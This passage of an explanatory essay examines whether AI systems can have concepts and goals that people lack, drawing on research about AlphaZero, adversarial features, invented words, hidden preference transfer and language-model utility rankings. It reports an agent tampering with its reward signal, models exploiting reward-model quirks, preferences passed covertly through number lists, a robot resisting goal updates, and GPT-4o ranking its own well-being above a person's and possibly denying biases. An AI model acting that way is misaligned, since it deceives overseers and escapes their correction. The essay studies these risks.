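In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, the alignment researcher Wentworth (2024) says that different minds will probably converge on much the same concepts, but he gives Yudkowsky's view that they won't about a 10 to 20% chance of being right. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that the match would depend on the kind of concept. An AI could well have a concept of electrons, since they are part of the environment it has to predict. He expects a worse match for concepts about possible actions, and the worst for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own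 workings. Human values don't fit neatly into any of these types.

Yudkowsky's example of a concept an AI might lack is "easy to understand". A proof is easy only relative to a mind that can follow it without much effort, and an AI may have nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by how well seven different types of method work on them, and have no single concept of "easy", though Yudkowsky would not be surprised if it had one. He considers human values heavily reflective, meaning that they often refer to the mind that holds them. Another commenter pointed out that much of what people value concerns their own experiences, such as happiness and pain. By contrast, a robot that wanted to minimise the amount of blue in the universe would hardly need to refer to itself.

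One reply is that an AI that predicts people has to model their values, because what people do depends on what they are trying to achieve. It would even help to model values that people fail to live up to, just as knowing the right answers to a maths exam helps someone predict students' mistakes. This is a good reason to expect a capable AI to have a concept of human values, but the commenter who made the point saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble them. Wentworth, returning to the discussion a year and a half later, added that an AI might have the concept "easy for a human to understand" and use it only to predict humans, rather than to guide its own thinking as we do.

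Another reply is that people's concepts differ too. Someone deaf from birth can think about electrons as well as anyone, but may have different concepts for some everyday actions. If people with different concepts can still cooperate, perhaps people and AIs can as well. However, all human brains have roughly the same design, which limits how far their concepts can diverge. An AI has no such limit, so the reply shows that some difference is harmless but not how much.

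A third objection is that an AI whose concepts had nothing in common with ours couldn't learn from our books. It would have to rediscover science through slow experiments, and people could switch it off long before it became dangerous. If it shared enough of our concepts to learn our science, it could probably learn about our values too. This objection is strong against the idea that an AI could be both totally alien and an immediate danger, but weaker against Yudkowsky's graded view. On that view, an AI could easily read a physics textbook and still have no concept that plays the role in its thinking that "pain" or "easy" plays in ours.

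### From thinking in a concept to wanting it

An AI can use a concept that people lack without having a goal defined by it. The hospital system, for example, predicted infections by a calculation no doctor could follow, but it had no goal defined by that calculation. A concept is part of an AI's goal only if the AI favours some outcomes over others because of it.

Still, an agent that plans by comparing outcomes can only prefer one outcome to another if its model of the world represents them differently. Del Rivo notes that even a paperclip maximiser needs a model that includes paperclips. In the discussion of his essay, Wentworth imagines an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. People ask it to improve their company in a way that they would accept after long deliberation. To do this, the AI needs something in its model of the fields to stand for "company" and something else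 to stand for "accept". These stand-ins might match our concepts throughout training but differ from them later.

One objection is that such a capable AI could easily predict what people would call "the company" and aim at that. This reverses the "gloobish" case, with the AI relying on *our* red light. Predicting our answers may not be enough for the AI to share our concept, but it could be enough for the AI to aim at the right thing.

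The objection is strongest when there is a person to ask. If the AI acts alone, there is no real answer for it to predict, so the answer to "would a person accept this?" depends on the AI's own idea of a person. The objector could reply that the AI can simulate a person and use the simulated answer, much as it does when it predicts human text. The AI probably has this ability, but it is uncertain whether training makes it aim at the simulated answer or at something else that happened to match that answer in training.

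This is another case of the proxy problem. Which goal the AI learns depends heavily on which is easier to learn, and that depends on the AI's concepts. Wentworth describes an extreme case in which the full description of a human concept in the AI's internal language is too long to fit inside the AI. In a milder case, the AI might need a million terms to express "the patient recovers" but only three to express the pattern behind the ratings, which people have no name for. Training would then tend to find that pattern first. If the AI can express both briefly, there is no special reason to expect it to learn a goal that people lack a concept for.

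If the AI ends up with a stand-in, the result could still have some value. Wentworth fears that an AI that cared about "humans" in its own odd sense would replace us with something that needs fewer resources to maintain. One commenter replied that those replacements might still be human in the ways that matter, as a person's mind running on a computer might be. Whether they would be depends, as with schmonesty, on where the stand-in differs from our concept.

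### When the agent's picture of the world changes

A goal can also lose its original meaning after training, when the AI revises its concepts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer determines which states of the world are better. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent must restate its goal in the new terms before it can plan.

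One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same whatever the agent believes about the world. But then the agent might tamper with the signal instead of heating the room.

De Blanc's own proposal is to match each state in the new model with states in the old one, and carry the values across:

U₁(j) = Σᵢ P(i | j) U₀(i)

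Here U₀(i) is the value of state i in the old model, and P(i | j) is the probability that state j in the new model corresponds to old state i. The new value U₁(j) is an average of old values. To find the probabilities, a program searches for the matching that lets each model best predict the other's behaviour. It translates a state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back and measures the error. It also compares what the agent would see in each state.

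De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers the corridor has five cells. The first goal in the table comes from de Blanc's example, and the second applies the same matching to an agent that wants to stand in the third cell from the left.

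| Cell in the new corridor | Matching cell in the old one | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The second goes to the fourth cell. In the old corridor, the third cell from the left was also the one next to the right-hand end, so the goal didn't distinguish between the two descriptions. In the new corridor they describe different cells, and the matching favours the one next to the right-hand end. If the programmers chose the original cell because a fire alarm hangs three paces from the left-hand door, the agent will now stand in the wrong place. The method can't account for this because it uses only the structure of the two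 models, not the reason anyone wanted the goal.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take far too much computation for a large model. Even with a better method, the old goal may not determine what to do about a distinction that nobody had drawn.

Most changes of belief don't threaten a goal. Del Rivo separates learning that a particular thing exists, such as a dog called Fido, from ceasing to believe in a whole class of things, such as dogs. Only the second kind threatens a goal, and some concepts may survive even that. A former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, recalled in the discussion of Wentworth's essay that Yudkowsky used to be fairly optimistic about this problem, because an idea like "carbon atoms in diamond" is stable. People have been through similar changes too, and they still wanted warm houses after physicists developed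 quantum theory.

Warmth was an easy case because the new physics could still describe it. An AI that wanted patients to recover, exactly as its developers intended, might come to model people in terms that don't clearly correspond to "patient" or "recover". It would then have to choose a way to restate its goal in the new terms. The restated goal could match the old one for every patient the hospital has ever treated, differ from it on new treatments, and be something people have no concept for.

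## Do AI systems already use concepts that people lack?

Some dogs can smell low blood sugar in a diabetic owner. People can't perceive this sign, but doctors understand the condition well. AI systems can likewise use an unfamiliar cue for a familiar concept. That is different from having an unfamiliar concept, or a goal based on one. There is good evidence that AI systems use unfamiliar cues and some evidence that they have unfamiliar concepts, but none of the best-known experiments shows an unfamiliar goal.

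### Chess ideas taught to grandmasters

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. It plays better than any person, but that might be only because it calculates further ahead, not because it has new concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

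They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and picks the one it rates highest. The researchers looked for the simplest direction v that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the chosen continuation, z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in a worse one, and v · z measures how much of the concept is present. A direction v that meets this condition represents a concept that is at least as present in the chosen continuation as in the worse one at every step.

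Many such directions will be familiar ideas or accidents, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another network could learn. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version, trained it on some positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept a direction only if it could be reconstructed better from activity from AlphaZero's own games than from activity from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 1.7% of the original candidates.

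Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles illustrating three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
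| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The study tested only four grandmasters and had no comparison group who studied unrelated puzzles. The four may simply have learned to expect odd-looking moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with top players, who look for unobvious moves anyway. When they ran a similar comparison with networks, those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on examples of a concept.

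It is also unclear how new the ideas are. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, tempting the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed the black king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster missed this combination. Schut and colleagues count an idea as new if it is either wholly new knowledge or a new way of reasoning with old knowledge. They concede that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

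This is still the best evidence of an unfamiliar concept, though people can learn the concept with effort. The grandmasters seem to have learned it from examples without a definition, as Cappelen and Dever thought people might do with the factor behind the early deaths. But AlphaZero's goal, to win or at least draw, is entirely familiar. During a game it steers towards positions that people have no name for, but only as a means to that end.

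### Patterns that people can't see

Small changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make an image classifier mistake a dog for a cat. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced many of them to patterns in ordinary photographs that help to predict what is in the picture.

In the paper's definitions, a feature f assigns a number to each picture x, and the correct label y is either +1 or −1. The feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every picture. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

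To show that such features matter, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly until a standard network put it in a different, randomly chosen category, then labelled it with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person. Yet a new network trained on it did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It must have learned from patterns that people can't see, and those patterns must also occur in real pictures of cats.

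The network uses an unfamiliar cue for a familiar concept, since it sorts pictures into the same categories as people do. Later work casts doubt on how much the cue has to do with cats. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made sets of pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features, and used them to train networks in four ways: learning from labels, matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and restoring pictures blurred by noise.

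| Picture collection | Features | Score when training uses labels, as in Ilyas and colleagues | Worst score across the four methods, relative to ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 0.854 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-robust | 0.823 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Robust | 0.407 | 0.672 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Non-robust | 0.396 | 0.134 |

The two columns use different scales, so it is more useful to compare robust and non-robust features within a column. Non-robust features, which people can't see, are almost as good as robust ones with labels, but far worse across all four methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and don't capture much about what is in the picture.

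That makes them less like a concept, but it doesn't make them harmless. An AI can learn a shortcut that works only with the training method its developers chose. Other training methods may also have invisible shortcuts. Li and colleagues built their non-robust pictures from networks trained with labels, and found that adversarial examples made for networks trained by one method rarely fooled networks trained by another.

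Some adversarial examples don't involve useful patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one trained network. They are just errors, because they don't help the network predict anything. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases.

The AI researcher David Krueger argued in 2026 that adversarial inputs are a main piece of evidence that AIs have "alien concepts". An AI may seem to grasp a concept well but fail on inputs that no person would find difficult, and people generally can't predict which ones. This is part of a wider argument about trust. When a person passes the bar exam, we can infer a good deal about what else they know, but we can infer less when an AI passes it.

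One reader asked whether the failures come from alien concepts or only from differences in how AIs process their inputs. Krueger knew of no research on the question in that form. The image experiments favour differences in processing, at least for classifiers. Similarly, people misjudge the length of lines in optical illusions, but we don't conclude that they have a strange concept of length.

A model that handles both pictures and text would allow a better test. Suppose it mistakes a doctored photograph of a dog for a cat. If it still identifies the animal correctly from a written description and answers questions about dogs as well as before, the problem is probably in its vision. If it also makes related mistakes in text, its concept of a dog is more likely the cause.

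Krueger's point about trust doesn't depend on the answer. A hospital needs to know whether an invisible change to a scan can reverse a diagnosis, regardless of why it happens. But this problem concerns whether the system will recognise a tumour, and we can infer little from it about what the system will try to do once it has.

### Words that only machines understand

If machines have their own concepts, people might need new words for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing such words in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, so their paper isn't evidence of this, but their method could help find concepts that people lack.

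The method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. Each training example pairs a preferred answer with a worse one, and the word comes to mean whatever separates them. In two of the paper's three trials, a model called Gemma learned a human concept, such as variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always picked 5 or 7, but the new word made its guesses much more varied.

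In the third trial, the researchers tried to learn a concept from the model. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word for whatever distinguished the highest-scoring answer from the lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not good", it refused to give a recipe. On average, Gemma scored the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. The gap is small partly because Gemma scores most answers 4. A preference for a recipe over a refusal is also easy to understand.

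In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained an invented word that made a newer Gemma model answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked the model for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never encountered the invented word, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

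Such words are called machine-only synonyms. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer produced flattery, with about a quarter of the training examples' effect. Asking for a "tiny" answer similarly produced wrong answers. Both words are unfamiliar cues for concepts that people already have.

Plain English descriptions also worked nearly as well as the invented words. The researchers asked the model what each new word meant and had Gemini condense its replies into a description. On average, the descriptions produced 83% of the intended change in behaviour, compared with 92% for the words themselves. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) tried the method on another small model. That model gave "brief" and "succinct" as synonyms for a word that shortened its answers. It also coined "poornessily" to describe answers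 suited to children, but Park and colleagues suspect the model was just confused.

These trials were unlikely to reveal an alien concept, because people had chosen nearly all the concepts. In one exception, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word for answers to which a stronger model assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. When asked for such an answer using the word, the model succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it was only given five examples. But a word trained to produce short answers also produced these more probable answers 72% of the time, so brevity may account for much of what makes an answer probable. Brevity can't be the whole explanation, because when the model was asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers, only 4% were short, but 24% were still more probable than the reference.

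### A love of cats hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that seems unrelated to it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and trained a "student" model on them. The student's training data did not include the instruction about cats, but the training made it more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

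*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is fragile in models that anyone can download. LoRA uses less computing power to train a model further by leaving its original numbers fixed and learning a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be, and the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. The effect disappeared when the researchers retrained the whole network instead.

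The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One student model originally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training at the best rank on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the conversation opened with the same line as in training, which told the model that it was Qwen. Without that line, the figure was 12.9%. In similar tests with cats and eagles, switching off the correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. Nief and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's paid training service for its own models, where Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect.

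The preference is familiar, even though the numbers are an unfamiliar way to transmit it. A later study, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), trains its teachers on sentences that begin "My favorite animal is the" to amplify a preference that every model in the study can already express.

Ordinary text can carry traces that are just as hard to spot. *Imprinting* (2026) compares answers from a teacher model that accepts harm with answers from one that avoids it. The words that matter are those where the models' predictions diverge, and they make up about 2% of the text. For the harm-avoiding teacher, they are concentrated among function words such as "the" or "of". They don't form an obvious vocabulary of safety for either teacher, so someone who checked the text for mentions of harm could easily miss them.

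The number experiment comes closest to being about goals, because one model passes a preference to another. It shows that an AI could acquire a goal from data in which no person would notice it. The goal need not be hard to understand, and in this case people found it by asking about animals.

### Why readable features are easier to find

There is also plenty of evidence that AI systems share human concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts correspond strongly to the program's internal activity, although the program learned without human games. In language models, researchers have found activity that tracks grammatical structure, positive or negative sentiment, and whether a statement is true.

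The usual method for finding concepts in a neural network can only find human ones. Researchers collect examples that people have labelled, such as positive and negative film reviews, and train a simple readout, called a probe, to predict the labels from the network's activity. Even if probes find nine out of ten human concepts in a network, we still don't know what share of the network's concepts people have.

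Other tools split a network's activity into components without using labels, but people then have to describe the components, and the ones that make sense to them get more attention. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim warn that researchers want to see human-like concepts in networks. They suggest that the "sentiment neuron" OpenAI reported in 2017 probably differs from the human concept of sentiment in ways that aren't clear from its name. Similarly, the component that Sheshadri and colleagues linked to reward-model biases also responded to text about chemistry.

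Failing to find human concepts in a network does not show that it uses alien ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could identify human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65%. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". But those layers are closer to the choice of a move, and may have discarded information that the network no longer needs or stored it in a form that the method does not detect.

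For the same reason, the share of components that nobody can explain would be an unreliable measure of how alien a network is. An unexplained component might be noise or two ordinary concepts that the tool merged. To show that it was a concept, researchers would need something like the AlphaZero test, in which another network or a person learns it and then does better on new cases. Schut and colleagues also roughly estimated how much AlphaZero's chess differs from people's. In one late layer, activity from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and activity from human games in 7,857, about 5% fewer. That suggests a large overlap, though a direction may not correspond to a concept.

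### From seeing to wanting

Most of this evidence is about perception, and the AlphaZero study is about new ways to reach a familiar goal. The evidence bears on goals indirectly, because the process by which a classifier learns to use patterns people can't see could also shape what an AI is rewarded for.

Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted sum of features, the same form as the formula for a goal, U. Training gives weight to any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. A reward model could also come to rely on patterns that people can't see. An AI trained to score well would then be in the adversary's position, because its training would favour any change that raised the score.

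Suppose people rate an image generator's pictures, and a reward model learns from their ratings. If the good pictures in the sample happened to share a texture too faint for the raters to notice, the reward model might give it weight, and the generator might learn to add it to every picture. If the generator then sacrificed other qualities to get more of the texture, its goal would be like that of the hospital AI that steers towards a pattern people have no name for.

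Experiments support both parts of this scenario, but only separately. Neural networks learn from patterns that people can't see, and language models learn to exploit the quirks of reward models, though people can describe the known quirks. Developers might prevent the two from combining by training reward models only on robust features. Ilyas and colleagues found that training image classifiers this way made them much harder to fool, but much of the protection disappeared when Li and colleagues used stronger attacks.

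## How can a goal made of familiar values be strange?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures like anyone else, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would book a very painful operation for next Tuesday rather than a mildly painful one for the day after. He knows that the first operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

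All the concepts here are familiar. The man is strange because he gives no weight to future pain that will fall on a Tuesday and full weight to future pain on any other day. (He does care about pain once Tuesday arrives, so his drives are also slightly context-bound.) Parfit considered this irrational, since the name of the day is no reason to care less about a pain. The philosopher Sharon Street replied in 2009 that someone who held the attitude consistently would be very odd but need not be making a mistake. On either view, a list of the things he cares about would not reveal what is odd about him.

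### Leaving out one value

A goal can weight familiar values strangely by giving one of them no weight at all. Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes minds that share nearly all human values but lack one. A powerful mind without boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over, might work out the best possible experience and then replay it forever.

A second mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but doesn't care whether anyone is conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure that such a mind is possible. He concludes that there are several values whose loss, even of just one, would make the future worthless even if everything else survived.

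Yudkowsky expects most possible minds to lack human boredom, which he regards as a quirk of how evolution built us. Any intelligent mind has reason to explore, but he argues that exploring is useful only up to a point. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with fixed but unknown odds should try several, then stay with the one that seems to pay best. Humans get bored and keep wanting something new after that point.

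These cases are not forecasts. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call the boredom case implausible because engineers who could give an AI every human value except one could almost surely also stop it from acting before they had finished. The cases may also be unusually harsh. Carlsmith reports the researcher Katja Grace's remark that they are quite specific ways of being slightly different.

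How much is lost when a value is missing depends on how values combine. If ten equally important values add up, losing one removes a tenth of the total, but if they multiply, losing one reduces the total to zero. *No Easy Eutopia*, part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), takes the second possibility seriously and concludes that the future could fall far short of its potential through single flaws that are easy to introduce by accident. Even when no value is missing, multiplying five factors that are each at half their best level gives only about 3% of the maximum.

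### Optimising for part of what people want

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a related result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about certain attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are scarce, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. A robot receives a proxy goal that depends on only some of these attributes. It keeps increasing the proxy for as long as it can, and nobody changes its goal.

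If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest level. If a missing attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in its goal, and get a better score.

That need not be a disaster, because the lowest level may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. They concern the set of all possible states that are at least as good for the person as some level of utility u. This set is compact if, roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If the set is compact for every u, however low, and a missing attribute can fall low enough, the robot will eventually leave the person at u or below. If the set is not compact for some u, the robot can pursue at least one proxy goal to the limit without guaranteeing this outcome.

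Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the level of the attribute, U is the person's utility and C measures resource use, so sensitivity is the gain in utility per unit of resources spent on that attribute. The condition holds if sensitivity falls towards zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to both utility and resource use, and each further unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources.

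Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designer cares about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, so the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue plus engagement, and can't push the other two below zero, ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, the true total rose at first, then levelled off and eventually fell below its starting point, whichever two attributes the system maximised.

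This supports Yudkowsky's argument only in part. Novelty can't fall below zero, so the theorem doesn't settle how bad a world without novelty would be. The theorem also depends on the goal never changing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if they keep updating the robot's goal to cover whatever matters most at the time. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't prevent them from changing its goal. Another solution is for the robot to leave all the attributes missing from its goal as they are, which is hard to arrange when nobody has listed them.

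### Why diminishing returns can matter more than weights

The theorem covers values that an AI's goal omits. An AI might instead care about everything people value, but in different proportions. Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide between two goods. If a units go to one and b to the other, people value the result at ln a + ln b. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, since doubling the amount of a good adds the same value however much there was before.

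An even split is best for people. A division into shares of a and b units is as good for them as an even split of 2√(ab) units, so this number measures how much is effectively left for them after the AI chooses.

| What the AI maximises | How it divides the 100 units | Even split that people would find equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 ln a + 0.1 ln b | 90 and 10 | 60 units |
| 0.99 ln a + 0.01 ln b | 99 and 1 | about 20 units |
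| 0.51a + 0.49b | 100 and 0 | 0 units |
| 0.51a^0.9 + 0.49b^0.9 | about 60 and 40 | about 98 units |

The first AI gives one good nine times the weight of the other, and the result is still worth 60 units to people. As the second good gets scarcer, the AI values each unit of it more, so it keeps some of it. The third AI weights the two goods almost equally but produces the worst possible result. It values a unit of the first good slightly more than a unit of the second, however many it already has, so it spends nothing on the second. The paperclip maximiser values paperclips in the same way.

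Exactly constant returns are a special case, though. The last AI in the table has the same weights as the third, but its returns diminish very slightly, and people lose almost nothing. A disaster in this example requires either very unequal weights or returns that hardly diminish.

In the formula for U, diminishing returns come from the features fᵢ, not the weights wᵢ. But how much of one good an AI will give up for another depends on both, so either can make its tradeoffs strange.

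A value with a small weight can also have a large effect if the AI can get reward for it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a large reward M for reaching its real goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. A flawed reward function also gives the agent M/20 for every step it spends in a state that is only a means to the goal. If M is 100 and the wait lasts 1,000 steps, reaching the goal earns about 0.1 per step on average, while staying in the means state earns 5, so the agent never moves on. A miser who saves for a better life but never spends anything makes a similar mistake.

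The log example seems to offer some hope. An AI of that kind with only a millionth of its weight on human flourishing would still spend a millionth of its resources on it, which would be a great deal if the AI controlled a galaxy. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would happen, because an AI's values would affect one another. An AI that wanted to preserve people might also want to edit them, just as people who love nature might still remove its most agonising parasites. The AI might also have a slightly wrong idea of what it means for people to get what they want. These worries are reasonable, but they are about how values interact and which concepts they involve, and a low weight on exactly the right value would be much less of a problem.

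### The price of a life in a language model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how language models weigh outcomes against each other. They described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that this formula matched the model's answers as closely as possible:

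P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here P is the probability that the model picks x over y, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between utilities into a probability. Equal utilities give a probability of 50%. If the formula fits well, a single ranking can account for most of the model's choices.

Among the 23 models tested, larger ones fitted better. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of the cases sampled.

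To find trade-off rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives at stake and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

In this formula, N is the number of lives, a measures how much weight the model gives to that number, and b measures how much it favours the country. GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny favouring one country if asked directly.

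The ratio of ten to one could come from a slight preference for one country in a model whose preferences barely depend on how many people are at stake. If two countries have the same a, and their values of b differ by d, the trade-off rate is e^(d/a). When d is 0.7 and a is 1, one life in the favoured country is worth about two in the other. When d is still 0.7 but a is only 0.3, it is worth about ten. Near-indifference to the number of people would also be a serious fault, but a different one from extreme favouritism.

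Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the rankings depended on how they asked. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the phrasing and the labels, and put the questions inside long records of software work. GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same, but every version still required it to choose.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries, in every pairing and in both orders. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others, as before. When they added a fifth point, "No preference", the model chose it every time.

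The forced answers still mean something, because a model with no leaning wouldn't produce a consistent ranking. But the leaning may be only a tie-breaker. Someone who values two lives equally might always pick the same one if they had to choose. If GPT-4o really valued one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, it should prefer saving one Japanese person to saving five Americans even when it could decline to choose. Alternatively, training may have taught the model to say "No preference" because people approve of that answer.

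A tie-breaker can still matter in practice. If two patients need the last intensive-care bed, the hospital's AI has to put one of them first. A slight preference would decide who gets the bed, even if the AI's stated principle was that all lives are equal.

Khan and colleagues also gave five models survey questions from 15 countries and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before comparing job applicants' cover letters also strongly affected some of their preferences.

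### Results from 2026

Newer studies disagree about how much wording matters. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) asked four OpenAI models about trolley problems, in which sacrificing one person saves several others. Different versions of the prompt changed the results by 69 to 100 percentage points. The study concludes that no single version reveals what a model would really endorse.

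Translation has a smaller effect in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), which tested eight models on 18 dilemmas. It changed the average probability of a choice by about 0.20 and reversed between two and six choices per model, though some comparisons between models still held. The study also identifies a problem with averaging over both orders of the options, as Mazeika and colleagues did, because a model that always picks the first option then looks exactly like an indifferent one. Mazeika and colleagues think such a model usually is indifferent, because their formula predicts its choices better after averaging.

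The wording of a question can also affect whether a model answers it differently in different languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared five models' answers to a questionnaire's economic questions in Spanish and English. Only one model's answers differed reliably between the two languages under the official wording, but four models' answers did when the questions were paraphrased.

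By contrast, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that models' decisions in concrete scenarios were highly stable across five versions of the prompt, while their descriptions of their own values were moderately sensitive to wording. Decisions may therefore be better evidence of a model's values than self-descriptions, at least when the scenario stays the same. This finding doesn't show whether inconsistency is itself a sign of an unusual kind of goal.

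The most direct follow-up, Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), repeated the forced-choice procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes included lives in different countries. The rankings were again coherent, and on average they correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing.

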